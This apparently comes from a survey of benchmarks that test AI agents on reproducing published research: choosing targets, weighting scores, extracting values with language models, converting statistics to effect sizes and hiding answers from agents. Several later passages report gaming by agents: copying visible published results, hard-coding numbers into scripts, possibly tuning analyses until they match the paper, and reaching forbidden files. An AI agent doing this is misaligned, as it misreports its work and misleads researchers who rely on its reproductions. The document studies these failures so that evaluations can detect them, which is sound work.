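One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a table from the Gaia space telescope that meet four conditions, including a distance limit of 250 parsecs. The answer, 864,268, is too specific to guess. At difficulty 4, the agent has to find the masses at which black hole mergers are most common. There are three such peaks, each with a median and both ends of a 90% interval, and the agent needs all nine numbers for credit. At difficulty 9, the agent has to write the part of a simulation program called Abacus that calculates gravitational forces, then measure the typical error in those forces,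 which is about 0.001%.

The instructions for the Abacus task explain the calculation in numbered steps, with formulas. This helps test whether an agent can carry out a difficult method, but makes the task a weaker test of whether the paper explains that method well enough. Authors may also prefer results they know will reproduce cleanly. Their time is a greater limitation, since few benchmarks could find an author willing to write tasks for every paper.

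Ye and colleagues tried a less laborious method for an extension called ReplicationBench-Plus. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper with its results visible and proposed up to ten tasks, and experts reviewed these and selected which to keep. This produced 58 tasks from 11 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues also had a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, propose the targets for RECLAIM, and one of the researchers reviewed every entry. MiniMax-M2.7 was later one of the four agents they tested, and it reproduced the fewest papers, 10, so proposing the targets does not seem to have helped it much.

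### Main results, robustness checks and descriptive statistics

A designer who wants to use whole tables still has to decide which kinds to include. Economics papers typically begin with descriptive statistics, such as the participants' average age and income. The main results follow, then perhaps an analysis of the mechanism behind them, and then robustness checks.

Kohler and colleagues compared agents' grades on these four kinds of table. Descriptive statistics were easier to reproduce than the others, probably because they need the right sample and variables but no regression. Grades on main results, mechanisms and robustness checks were similar. A benchmark with many descriptive tables will therefore produce higher scores, so it makes sense to report the scores for those tables separately.

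The similar grades also suggest that a designer who only wants to compare agents could save computing time by dropping the robustness tables, without changing the average score much. The tables are worth keeping if the aim is to check a paper, because readers use them to judge whether the main result depends on one particular choice. An agent that reproduces only the main table will not detect an error in a paper's claim that its result survives 20 alternative analyses.

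### Tables and figures

Numbers in tables are much easier to score than figures. Kohler and colleagues built software that lets an agent redraw a figure from the data. In the example they show, the redrawn figure has the same main trends as the original but differs visibly in places. Grading such differences automatically requires a model that can interpret images. Kohler and colleagues report no scores for figures because they don't know whether these models grade them consistently.

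Some papers present their main result only as a graph, so a benchmark that leaves figures out can miss it. Alizadeh and colleagues ask for a specific fact from a figure in 93 of their 221 questions. Ye and colleagues accept only text and numbers, but in the task about black hole masses, the agent reports where a curve's peaks are, which a program can check. This works when the important feature of the figure is easy to put into numbers. It is less suitable for a map or a complicated network diagram.

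### How the weights change the score

After choosing the targets, the designer must decide how much each one counts. Suppose the budget study is now a full paper, with a main table of 40 cells and a robustness table of 200. The researchers weight the answers in the main table so that the sample resembles the town's population. They leave the weights out of most of the robustness checks, but the paper does not make this clear. Agent A uses the weights everywhere and agent B never uses them. The focal claim is the main table's estimate of the explanation's effect on trust.

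| | Main table, 40 cells | Robustness table, 200 cells | All cells pooled | Average of the two tables | Focal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 36 correct (90%) | 60 correct (30%) | 40% | 60% | Correct |
| Agent B | 16 correct (40%) | 160 correct (80%) | 73% | 60% | Wrong |

Pooling the cells puts B far ahead, because five-sixths of them are in the robustness table. Averaging the table scores produces a tie. Scoring only the focal claim gives A full marks and B none. Each agent's answers are the same under all three methods, and each agent made only one mistake.

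Pooling has an even larger effect across papers. If all the cells in Kohler and colleagues' collection were pooled, the paper with 1,433 cells would count about 72 times as much as the one with 20, and would make up a tenth of the total score. They avoid this by averaging the cells within each table and then the tables within each paper. Ye and colleagues also calculate a score for each paper before averaging across papers.

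The Alzheimer's studies show the same effect with real results. The agents matched 25 of the 35 findings, or 71%, but the average of the five studies' match rates was 53%. One study supplied 16 of the findings, most of them true-or-false statements, and the agents matched all 16. Another study had three numerical findings, and the agents matched none of them.

A stricter rule is to count a paper only if the agent gets every task right. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, this lowers Claude Code's score from 93.4% of tasks to 78.0% of papers, and Codex's from 62.1% to 35.8%. There are about four tasks per paper, so if Claude Code's errors were scattered at random, it would get every task right on about 76% of papers, close to the actual figure. Codex would do so on less than a quarter. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in certain papers, which fits with its failure to run some replication packages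 at all. Reporting both scores reveals this pattern, but papers with more tasks are harder to pass under the stricter rule, since each extra task is another chance to fail.

Benchmarks also need a rule for scoring blank answers. Suppose agent C gets 36 of the 40 cells in the main table right and never attempts the robustness table. If the scorer ignores blanks, C gets 90%. If blanks count as wrong, C gets 45% when the tables are averaged and 15% when the cells are pooled. Kohler and colleagues leave missing results out of their main grades, but including them changes which agent scores highest at the level of whole papers. Counting blanks is more informative for someone who needs a complete reproduction.

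All of these rules score final results. PaperBench and ReplicatorBench also give credit for intermediate steps, through weighted rubrics and checkpoints.

### Fixing the targets before the agents run

The designer has to choose the targets and their weights before seeing any agent's results. Someone who chose them afterwards could make almost any attempt look successful. If a paper has 20 results and an agent has a 30% chance of reproducing each one independently, it has a 99.9% chance of reproducing at least one.

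A designer might do something similar with good intentions, by removing a target that seems faulty because every agent fails on it. Sometimes the target is faulty, but a designer who looks for faults only in the failed tasks will gradually make the benchmark easier and favour the agents used to test it. Changing the weights after testing causes the same problem. In the example above, that change alone turns a large lead for B into a win for A.

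Salunkhe and colleagues fix each target in advance, along with the requirement for a match and the computing budget. If a target turns out to be badly specified, their marking scheme allows partial credit for an agent that reproduced a closely related result, so they don't have to replace the target halfway through. Holtdirk and colleagues publicly registered their methods on 10 June 2026, before the main analysis. They had already used 10 of the 180 studies to develop their system, so they recalculated the share of matching conclusions without those studies. It fell from 80% to 79%.

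Designers still have to correct real errors, as happened with CORE-Bench. The fair way is to check both successful and failed tasks, publish the changes and rescore every agent on the corrected version.

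## Extracting effect sizes, confidence intervals and p-values from papers

After choosing the targets, the benchmark's designers have to copy the reported values from each paper into the answer key. If a value is copied wrong, agents that reproduce the correct result will be marked wrong. People can copy the values by hand when a benchmark has one focal claim per paper, but Kohler and colleagues needed more than 14,000 table cells, so they used a language model.

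### Turning a printed table into labelled cells

Kohler and colleagues render the paper's pages as images, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reads the tables from these. This worked better than using the text stored in the PDF, probably because stored text often loses the layout. If a cell is blank, for instance, the numbers after it can seem to belong one column further left.

For each cell, the model returns the row and column, their labels, and the content as printed. It also splits the content into a number, a type of statistic and a count of significance stars, the asterisks that mark small p-values. If the number is a standard error or a p-value, the model records which coefficient it belongs to. Two cells from the invented budget study would look like this:

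| Part of the record | Upper cell | Lower cell |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Explanation, column 1 | Explanation, column 1 |
| Printed content | 0.18* | (0.08) |
| Number | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Type of statistic | Coefficient | Standard error |
| Stars | 1 | 0 |
| Belongs to | – | The coefficient above |

The type and the link matter because "(0.08)" is ambiguous on its own. Some papers put t-statistics or p-values in the brackets, and readers can often tell which only from a note under the table.

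Finally, the software copies the structured table and deletes every value and significance star from the copy. The labels remain, so the agent can fill in the table without seeing the results. The original becomes the answer key. A misread number makes one cell of the key wrong, but a misread column label can make a whole column wrong, because the agent then calculates something the paper never reported there.

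The team checked 24 tables from five randomly chosen papers by hand. The model read all the upright tables correctly. In tables printed sideways or running over several pages, it occasionally got the second or third decimal place wrong. That hardly matters if it reads 12.347 as 12.341, but reading 0.18 as 0.13 lowers the value by more than a quarter.

The result is good, but the check was small. Even if all 24 tables had been perfect, up to about 12% of the tables in the full collection could contain an error, at 95% confidence. Tables from the same paper also tend to share a layout, so 24 tables from five papers are weaker evidence than 24 from different papers.

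The 8% of tables lost to extraction problems came from 18 of the 48 papers. The lost tables were probably mostly long or awkwardly laid out, in which case the benchmark is missing some of the more complicated results.

### How accurately language models extract results

Most evidence on extraction accuracy comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and therefore depends on copying them correctly. People often make errors here too. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found extraction errors in about two thirds of published meta-analyses that compare two treatments. In 7% of cases, the errors changed whether the combined result was statistically significant.

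Language models do well when the information is stated plainly. *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, a 2025 research letter, reports that Claude 2, already an old model by then, filled in a 58-item form for ten clinical trials with 94.8% accuracy overall, but only 78% in the weakest of the form's six areas. Simsa and colleagues tested five newer models on 43 psychology papers and found accuracies of 79.6% to 91.3%. The models did better on facts stated word for word than on those they had to infer. Both tests covered much more than numerical results.

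Numerical results are harder to extract. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) tested three models in April 2025 on 58 clinical trials. The models found between 21% and 76% of the statistical results, depending on the model and the instructions. The results they did extract were usually correct. Across all types of information, 87.8% of the errors were missing values, 10.3% were wrong values and 0.7% were wrong units. Most of the remaining errors were answers that were too vague.

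Missing values do less harm to a benchmark than wrong ones, because a designer can see that a cell is empty. A wrong value can go unnoticed, as when a model gave the size of a control group as 32 instead of 17. Telling the model which outcomes to look for increased the share of information it found by about 15% on average, while asking it to review its own work added less than 2%.

Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields and found that accuracy fell as the models had to connect more pieces of information. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct answers and adds few wrong ones. The average F1 was 0.70 for sample sizes, 0.26 for pairing each predictor with its outcome, and 0.00 when the models also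 had to supply the statistical method, any conditions and the effect size.

The model swapped the predictor and the outcome in 15.5% of the wrong answers that involved pairs of variables. It also often attached a real pair of variables to the method, condition or effect size of a different analysis. This mistake accounted for 21.6% of the wrong answers when the model read one paper at a time and had to give at least the method.

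The score of zero probably makes the models look worse than they are. For the same task, Tan and D'Souza also report that the models found 32% to 45% of the correct records, depending on how many results a paper contained. Both figures can be right only if the two calculations used different matching rules. In addition, a single annotator produced the whole answer key.

Extraction errors can carry over into a study's conclusions. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six open-weight models extracted data from 90 papers on intercropping, or growing two or more crops together. The best average score was 0.577 on a scale similar to F1. Some of the shortfall came from failed runs, since one model returned nothing for 42 papers even with the simplest method. Lu and colleagues then repeated a published meta-analysis with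 the extracted data. Most combinations of model and method found the right direction for the relationship between crop timing and efficient land use, but got its size wrong.

These scores are much worse than those for reading tables because a meta-analysis also requires someone to decide which number is the result for a particular comparison, group of patients and date. Kohler and colleagues asked the model only to copy every cell with its labels. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the outputs of three automated systems and found that mistakes about what a result referred to could change the statistical inputs and carry through to the final report. For a benchmark, it therefore seems safer to have the model copy whole tables and a person choose the focal estimate from them.

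### Converting test statistics to Cohen's d

Holtdirk and colleagues use Cohen's *d* as a common scale. It is easiest to calculate from each group's mean, standard deviation and sample size. *AutoForest* (2026), a system that extracts and plots trial results, collects these statistics for continuous outcomes such as blood pressure.

Many papers give only a test statistic. Holtdirk and colleagues first convert it to a correlation, *r*, and then convert the correlation to *d*. For a t-statistic, the standard formulas are:

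r = t / √(t² + df)

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Here *df* is the residual degrees of freedom. In the budget study, *t* is 2.25 and *df* is 398, so *r* = 2.25 / √(5.06 + 398) = 0.112. The second formula gives *d* = 0.224 / √(1 − 0.0126), or about 0.23, which matches the value calculated earlier from the standard deviation. Combining the two formulas gives a shortcut, *d* = 2*t* / √*df*.

The other common statistics need a different first step:

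| Statistic | Formula for r | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| F | √(F / (F + df₂)) | F has one numerator degree of freedom, so F = t²; df₂ is the residual degrees of freedom |
| χ² | √(χ² / N) | The test has one degree of freedom; N is the sample size |
| z | z / √N, or tanh(z / √(N − 3)) | Each is an approximation, and they nearly agree for small effects in large samples |

For the budget study, all of them give a *d* of about 0.23. The formulas for F and χ² wouldn't work if the town had tested three versions of its explanation at once. The F-statistic would show whether the groups differed, but there would be no single difference to express as *d*.

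F and χ² statistics also have no sign. Holtdirk and colleagues record every original effect as positive and make the new effect negative only if the agent concludes that the effect runs the opposite way. An agent that chooses the wrong conclusion can therefore reverse the sign of a correct estimate.

The formula *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) assumes two groups of equal size. Suppose only 40 of the 400 people had read the explanation and *t* was still 2.25. The correct *d* would be about 0.38, but the formula would still give 0.23.

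Control variables can change the converted *d* even when the explanation's effect on trust stays the same. Suppose the researchers add age and education to the regression, and these explain half of the remaining variation in trust. The coefficient stays at 0.18, but its standard error falls to about 0.057, which raises the t-statistic to 3.18 and the converted *d* to 0.32. An agent that leaves out these variables could match the coefficient and still get *d* wrong.

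Holtdirk and colleagues accept that converting to *d* loses some precision but makes studies comparable. They cite a 2023 article by van Assen, Stoevenbelt and van Aert, who describe such conversions as "questionable" in the title. If all the papers in a benchmark report regression coefficients, comparing those directly is simpler.

### How rounding limits the answer key

Even if someone copies the budget study's figures perfectly, rounding leaves the results uncertain. A printed coefficient of 0.18 could be anything from 0.175 to 0.185, and a printed standard error of 0.08 could be anything from 0.075 to 0.085. The true t-statistic could therefore range from 0.175 / 0.085 = 2.06 to 0.185 / 0.075 = 2.47. Across that range, *d* rises from 0.21 to 0.25 and the p-value falls from 0.040 to 0.014.

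Most of this uncertainty comes from the standard error, which rounding can change by about 6%, compared with 3% for the coefficient. Rounding matters more when the printed numbers are smaller. A coefficient of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 is consistent with a t-statistic from 1 to 5. With 398 degrees of freedom, *d* could be from 0.10 to 0.50. The answer key would probably list 0.20. If the unrounded value were 0.35, an agent that repeated the analysis exactly would differ from the key by 0.15, three times the stricter tolerance that Holtdirk and colleagues use.

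More decimal places make *d* much more precise. If the budget study had reported 0.180 and 0.080, *d* would lie between 0.223 and 0.228. A t-statistic reported as 2.25 would narrow the range further, to between 0.225 and 0.226. Using a test statistic from the text, or unrounded output from the authors' code, is therefore better than dividing two rounded numbers from a table.

### Recovering a standard error from an interval

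Some papers report a confidence interval but no standard error. All 112 confidence intervals in the tables that Kohler and colleagues extracted come from one paper. Confidence intervals are much more common in medicine.

For an ordinary regression coefficient, the 95% interval extends the same distance on each side, so the standard error is:

SE = (upper limit − lower limit) / (2 × critical value)

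For a 95% interval, the critical value is 1.96 in large samples, 1.97 with 398 degrees of freedom and 2.23 with only 10. For a 90% interval in a large sample it is about 1.64, so the calculation depends on which confidence level the paper uses. The budget study's interval runs from 0.02 to 0.34, which gives a standard error of 0.32 / 3.93 = 0.081. Allowing for rounding, the standard error is between 0.079 and 0.084. The printed standard error of 0.08 gives a wider range, 0.075 to 0.085, because the formula divides the rounding error in the interval by almost four.

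Ratios need an extra step. A risk ratio compares the probability of an event in two groups, an odds ratio compares the odds, and a hazard ratio compares the rate at which the event happens over time. For all of them, 1 means no difference. Researchers usually calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio and then convert the limits back, so the printed interval is lopsided. The formula therefore has to use the logarithms of the limits:

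SE of the log ratio = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / (2 × 1.96)

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reproduces a plot from a medical review of cholera vaccines that shows both the risk ratios with their 95% confidence intervals and the standard errors of the log risk ratios. In one trial, the risk ratio was 0.55, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.74. Taking the natural logarithms of the interval's limits and dividing their difference by 3.92 gives (−0.301 + 0.892) / 3.92 = 0.151, which matches the printed standard error of 0.15. Without the logarithms, the result would be 0.084.

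The other trial had a risk ratio of 0.24, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.30. The formula gives 0.117, while the plot shows 0.11. Rounding of the limits could explain the difference, since it allows any value from 0.106 to 0.128.

The same plot can be used to check quickly for copying errors. The estimated ratio should lie halfway between its confidence limits on the log scale, so it should equal the square root of their product. For the first trial, √(0.41 × 0.74) is 0.55, which matches the ratio.

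Multiplying the logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55, gives an approximate *d*. The conversion assumes that the yes-or-no outcome comes from splitting a continuous scale in two, and that answers on that scale follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal distribution.

### What p-values and stars reveal

An exact p-value can narrow down the test statistic. If the budget study reports p = 0.025 from a two-sided test with 398 degrees of freedom, the t-statistic must be between 2.24 and 2.26 in absolute value. The table's rounded coefficient and standard error allow a much wider range. The sign has to come from the coefficient or the text.

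"p < 0.05" sets only a lower limit on the size of an effect. With 398 degrees of freedom, the t-statistic must be more than 1.97 from zero, so *d* must be at least about 0.20 in magnitude, but it could be 0.21 or 2.1. Treating the p-value as exactly 0.05 therefore gives the smallest effect consistent with the paper. It would be more honest to enter the result in the answer key as an inequality, or to choose another target.

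Stars can give both an upper and a lower limit, but their meaning varies. Kohler and colleagues follow a convention common in economics, where one star means p < 0.1, two mean p < 0.05 and three mean p < 0.01. In psychology, one star more often means p < 0.05, and two mean p < 0.01. With 398 degrees of freedom, one star implies a *d* between 0.17 and 0.20 under the economics convention and between 0.20 and 0.26 under the psychology one.

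A coefficient and its stars also give a rough standard error. If 0.18 has one star in the psychology style, its standard error is between about 0.070 and 0.092. This range is narrow enough to catch a misread number, but probably too imprecise for an answer key.

### Extraction errors and how they show up

Because a t-statistic, p-value and confidence interval are all connected, many extraction errors produce numbers that don't fit together. The budget study shows how:

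| Error | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong units | 0.18 and 0.08 become 18 and 8 | Only the size of the coefficient looks odd; t, p and d do not change |
| Misplaced decimal point in one number | 1.8 with a standard error of 0.08 gives t = 22.5 | The printed p-value of 0.025 is far too large for that t |
| Reversed sign | 0.18 becomes −0.18 | The estimate lies outside its own interval, 0.02 to 0.34 |
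| t-statistic read as a standard error | 0.18 / 2.25 gives t = 0.08 | A coefficient with a star has a t-statistic near zero |
| Standard error read as a standard deviation | 0.18 / 0.08 gives d = 2.25 | Almost everyone would have had to give the same answer on the 1-to-5 scale |
| Wrong degrees of freedom | t = 2.25 with df = 1 gives d = 4.5 | The p-value would be 0.27, not 0.025 |
| Result from another analysis | The model copies the figures for men only | The numbers all fit together; only the labels and sample size differ |

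Unit errors are hard to catch because they often affect the coefficient and the standard error equally. Kohler and colleagues informally checked coefficients that were far from the published value and found that most involved differences in scale, as when a paper reported dollars and its data were in cents. Their program rescales some numbers that seem to be off by a power of ten, but it missed some of these cases. Rescaling can also hide an agent's mistake when the agent really did misplace a decimal point. Recording the unit with each target would avoid some of this guesswork.

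The clearest example of confused statistic types comes from the agents' submissions to Holtdirk and colleagues. In nine runs, the agent used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the sizes of the differences and adds up the ranks of those in one direction. The sample size was 5 and the sum was 15, the highest possible (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), but even that sum gives an exact two-sided p-value no lower than 0.0625. The agent labelled the 15 as a z-score, which would be overwhelming evidence, and the conversion produced a *d* of about 40,000. The tanh formula in the table above gives the same absurd number.

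Holtdirk and colleagues caught these runs because they manually reviewed every *d* above 10 or below −10. They excluded all 20 runs, out of 6,300, that fell outside this range. In another nine of the 20, the conversion had used the numerator degrees of freedom, which was one, instead of the residual degrees of freedom. The last two reported an implausible z-score of about 31.

A limit of 10 catches only the most extreme mistakes. With one degree of freedom, *d* is twice the t-statistic, so the error passes unnoticed unless *t* is above 5. In the budget study, it would produce a *d* of 4.5, about 20 times too high, without triggering a review. Recalculating the p-value would reveal it. Agents already have to submit the test statistic, degrees of freedom, sample size and, where they can, the p-value, so a program could run this check automatically for most runs.

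Arithmetic checks can't catch a correct number taken from the wrong place, because the coefficient, interval and p-value reported there can also agree with one another. *meta-pipe* (2026), an automated system for meta-analysis, sometimes extracts from the wrong table, picks the wrong main outcome, or confuses results for all patients in the groups they were assigned to with results for only those who followed the treatment plan.

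### Checking the numbers by program

Statcheck, a tool that Nuijten and Polanin recommended for meta-analyses in 2020, searches a paper for test results in the standard psychology format, such as "t(398) = 2.25, p = .025". It recalculates the p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, then flags any result whose reported p-value doesn't match. It would accept this example but flag the same result reported with "p = .25".

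A check like this has to allow for rounding. If it calculates *t* from the rounded numbers in the budget study's table, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.014 to 0.040, so it should flag the result only if the printed p-value or stars fall outside that range. Otherwise it will raise many false alarms about papers that print few decimals.

Statcheck relies on a fixed format, so it misses most results in regression tables. A benchmark designer who has already turned those tables into labelled cells can write a similar check, because the labels link each standard error to its coefficient. The program can divide each coefficient by its standard error and compare the result with the significance stars. It can also test whether each estimate lies inside its confidence interval and whether the degrees of freedom fit the sample size.

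A check can fail because the model misread the page or because the authors published inconsistent numbers, so someone has to look at the paper. If the error is in the paper, the designer should record it and either choose a different target or correct the answer key from the authors' output. Changing the number without recording the error would hide a problem that a reproduction benchmark might be meant to find.

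A number is much faster to check against the paper if the model records where it found it. Simsa and colleagues required a word-for-word quotation for every answer and told the models to write "check" when they were unsure. They found that models tend to invent an answer if they can't decline. A model's stated confidence is less useful. The confidence scores in *meta-pipe* are uncalibrated (nobody has established how often an answer with a given score is right), so they are useful only for deciding which answers to review first.

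### Extracting everything twice

A second reader has to find the result independently to catch a correct number taken from the wrong analysis. According to *meta-pipe*, the widely used PRISMA guidelines for reporting reviews recommend at least two independent extractors. Li and colleagues had two trained researchers independently check their answer key and discuss any disagreements, with medical experts advising on the choice of variables. Tan and D'Souza used one annotator and argued that factual extraction did not require measuring agreement between annotators. Their argument is hard to accept because errors turn up often in published meta-analyses.

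Suppose two people each misread 5% of 14,214 cells, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each makes about 700 errors, but they are both wrong on only about 36 cells, and usually in different ways. They disagree on roughly 1,400 cells, which a third person can settle. Checking only those takes far less work than rechecking every cell, although the first two people still have to extract everything.

Comparing the answers of two language models can help catch extraction errors. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same information. Where they agreed, they were right 94% of the time, compared with about 80% for a single model. The share of invented answers fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

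The remaining 6% shows that models sometimes make the same mistake. This is more likely if they work from the same badly converted PDF or if two columns have nearly identical labels. Giving one model the page image and the other the extracted text would make their errors less alike. For a benchmark with one number per paper, a person can check every value. For thousands of cells, a designer could have people review the disagreements, the failed consistency checks and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would also give an estimate of how many errors remain.

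## What the agent is given and how the answers are kept from it

An accurate answer key is useful only if the agent can't see it. The published results are in the paper, often in the replication package, and usually on the web, so material that helps an agent carry out an analysis can also contain the answer. The designer has to decide what to give the agent, remove the results from that material, and check afterwards that the agent calculated its numbers rather than copying them.

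### What each material turns the test into

In CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues ask the same questions at all three levels of difficulty, which makes it easy to see how the materials change the test. In 2024, their best agent completed 60% of the tasks at the easiest level and 21% at the hardest. The agent doesn't have to run any code at the easiest level, so it failed there only when it couldn't find or read a figure. An agent gets a Dockerfile at the middle level but not at the hardest, so if it passes the middle level but fails the hardest, it probably has trouble setting up software rather than finding results.

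The agent does not choose a statistical method at any of these levels, since the authors' code already contains every choice. In ReplicatorBench's easier setting, Nguyen and colleagues supply code along with the new data, and the agent has to get the code running. In the harder setting, they supply no code, and the agent writes the analysis from the original study's description of its method.

The agent has the original paper in both settings, so it can see the results it is trying to replicate, as Kohler and colleagues point out. This matters less for a replication, where new data may not agree with the paper, than for a reproduction, where the printed result is usually the answer. Only 20 of the 39 claims met the human teams' criteria for a successful replication, so an agent that trusted the paper would get about half the verdicts right.

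An agent needs web access to find new data, but this risks exposing it to papers, code and other people's reproduction reports. Nguyen and colleagues allow web access only in the first stage, when the agent reads the paper and searches for data. For the later stages they supply prepared data, so an agent that found the wrong data set isn't penalised again.

| What the agent gets | What it has to do | Example |
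|---|---|---|
| Output of a finished run | Find the right figure | CORE-Bench, easiest level |
| Code, data and a recipe for the software environment | Run the code, then find the figure | CORE-Bench, middle level |
| Code and data, without the recipe | Get the code to work | CORE-Bench, hardest level; SocSci-Repro-Bench |
| Data and a methods description without results | Write the analysis | Kohler and colleagues |
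| Data, a claim and an abstract | Choose an analysis and write it | Holtdirk and colleagues, shortest version |
| New data and the original paper | Adapt the analysis to a new sample | ReplicatorBench, harder setting |

The available software can change the task too. Some packages in SocSci-Repro-Bench need Stata, a commercial statistics program that was missing from the test environment. Alizadeh and colleagues told Codex to convert Stata scripts to R, so it had to partly reimplement the analysis instead of just rerunning it. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating code into Python led to fewer failed runs, but they warn that translation can lose information and produce wrong results.

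The instructions an agent gets can also change its score. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Codex the same prompt as Claude Code, it averaged 47.2% on SocSci-Repro-Bench. They then added advice on missing packages, broken file paths and similar problems, and its score rose to 62.1%. Codex therefore had more help than Claude Code in the published comparison, and it still scored much lower.

### Removing the results and auditing the agent

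In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues let agents see the published results, and the agents often copied them. An agent that can see the target may also keep changing its code until the output matches. The team therefore stopped showing agents the paper. Instead, a language model reads it and writes a methods description, which covers the research question, the data, each processing step and the specification of every regression. The team instructs the model to leave out estimates, p-values, significance stars and the direction of any effect. They also check the descriptions of the tables for stray numerals.

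For the invented budget study, such a description could include the regression of trust on treatment among all 400 adults, but not the finding that the explanation raised trust. The instructions allow sample sizes, which help an agent notice that it has dropped the wrong participants but also reveal some of the observation counts it is supposed to work out.

The agent receives this description, the blanked tables and the data in its own folder. The paper and the original code are on the same computer, outside that folder, so the agent could reach them if it broke the rules and the software failed to stop it. Kohler and colleagues audit every run for such access. A program searches the log of the agent's actions for file paths and web addresses, classifies each as allowed or forbidden, and flags commands that fetch web pages. GPT-5.4-mini then reads the log and the agent's files and rates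 the run on a scale from clean to severe violation. It flags too many runs, so the researchers inspect the suspicious ones by hand and repeat any in which they find a leak.

They also check for hard-coded results, which are numbers that the agent typed into its script instead of calculating them from the data. GPT-5.4-mini checked 335 runs for these and classed 42 as not clean. Those 42 runs had an average grade of 2.55 on a scale where an A is 5, compared with 3.03 for the clean runs. Agents that copied correct answers should have scored unusually well, so the lower grades are more consistent with agents typing in guesses where their code didn't work. However, the comparison can't rule out copying in any individual run.

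Neither audit would catch an agent that remembered a published coefficient and tried different models until one produced it, because every number in the final script would come from the data. RECLAIM's scoring also includes an audit of where each result came from.

A benchmark that supplies the authors' code can't hide the replication package, so Alizadeh and colleagues cleaned the packages in SocSci-Repro-Bench instead. Three research assistants removed titles, authors' names and research goals from scripts, bibliographies and folder names. They also deleted saved results, which could have contained the answers, and preregistration documents, in which researchers set out their plans before a study. Alizadeh and colleagues then gave Claude Code the original papers and had it search the packages for anything left over. It found more names in folder paths and links to personal repositories.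 The team replaced these by hand and updated the scripts to match. During the test, the agents could install software but not search the web.

Kohler and colleagues, by contrast, give the agent the paper's title in the prompt and forbid it to search for the paper. An agent that follows this instruction won't look up the results, but the title may still help it recall them.

### How much the extra information helps

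The largest measured gain comes from supplying the authors' code. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI CODING AGENTS IN SOCIAL SCIENCE*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used five levels of information:

- the research question and data
- the methods text as well
- the published results as well
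- the authors' code as well
- the complete package, with web access

With the least information, Claude Code got both the sign and the significance stars right for 68.6% of the coefficients, and Codex for 77.8%. Adding the regression specification raised these figures to 92.5% and 97.8%. (The paper also attributes the lower figures to the methods text, so it is unclear exactly how little information the agents had.) With the specification, Claude Code matched only 17.2% of the odds ratios to three decimal places, and Codex 58.1%. Both matched all of them when given the authors' code.

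The code made such a difference because the paper and its supplement leave out four choices about preparing the data. One is what to do with 999,996, a value that stands for "no answer" in the income variable. Without the code, an agent has to guess. Even at the lowest level, though, the researchers told the agents which survey columns to use and how to recode the answers.

Showing the agents the published results did not increase their exact matches on odds ratios, which came to 14.7% for Claude Code and 56.9% for Codex. Most runs evidently did not copy the table. On a stricter measure, which also required the test statistic and significance stars to match, Codex's average rose from 1.1% to 39.4%. Two of its five runs were almost perfect, while two others matched almost nothing. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that in the successful runs Codex had found the original Stata routine and rounding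 rules. It might also have adjusted its analysis until the results agreed with the table, and someone would have to inspect its code to find out.

All 72 coefficients come from one study and depend on the same few choices, so the percentages could be very different for another paper. Holtdirk and colleagues used a much larger sample to test whether the amount of information given to the agent matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the full paper, the paper without its methods section, or the abstract alone, and found almost no effect.

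| Text given to the agent | Within 0.05 of the original *d* | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 24% | 50% |
| Paper without methods section | 24% | 52% |
| Abstract only | 22% | 46% |

A statistical test found no evidence that the rates differed at the tighter tolerance (p = 0.67). That is surprising if methods sections are meant to tell readers how to carry out the analysis. One explanation is that the agent always had the data and a clearly stated claim, which may be enough to suggest an obvious test. The agent also still had the results section, where the text and table notes often describe the model. For some studies, the agent had data from a later replication, so even a perfect description of the method might not have led to the original number.

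The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because with 169 studies, each rate for the tighter tolerance has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The full paper contains the published result, which Holtdirk and colleagues told the agent not to reuse. The agent seems to have mostly obeyed, since it came within 0.05 of the original effect in only a quarter of the studies. An agent that copied the result would have come that close in nearly all of them.

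Kohler and colleagues changed only the level of detail, replacing their structured descriptions of ten papers with ordinary prose that left out the specification of each table column. The average grade fell by about a third of a letter, which is within the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. Together with the immigration study, this suggests that a designer who checks only the direction of effects can give agents a fairly brief description, while matching exact values may require details that only the code contains.

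### Impossible tasks and prompts that ask for agreement

Giving an agent the paper can do harm when the right answer is that the result cannot be reproduced. The ten "No Data" tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench test for this. Alizadeh and colleagues ran the whole benchmark with the paper's PDF added to each anonymised package, and then again with a prompt that urged the agent to agree with the paper. The prompt, presented as a way to measure uncertainty, told the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the paper's.

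| What the agent had | Claude Code, all 221 tasks | Claude Code, 10 impossible tasks | Codex, all 221 tasks | Codex, 10 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and PDF | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| The same, with the prompt urging agreement | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

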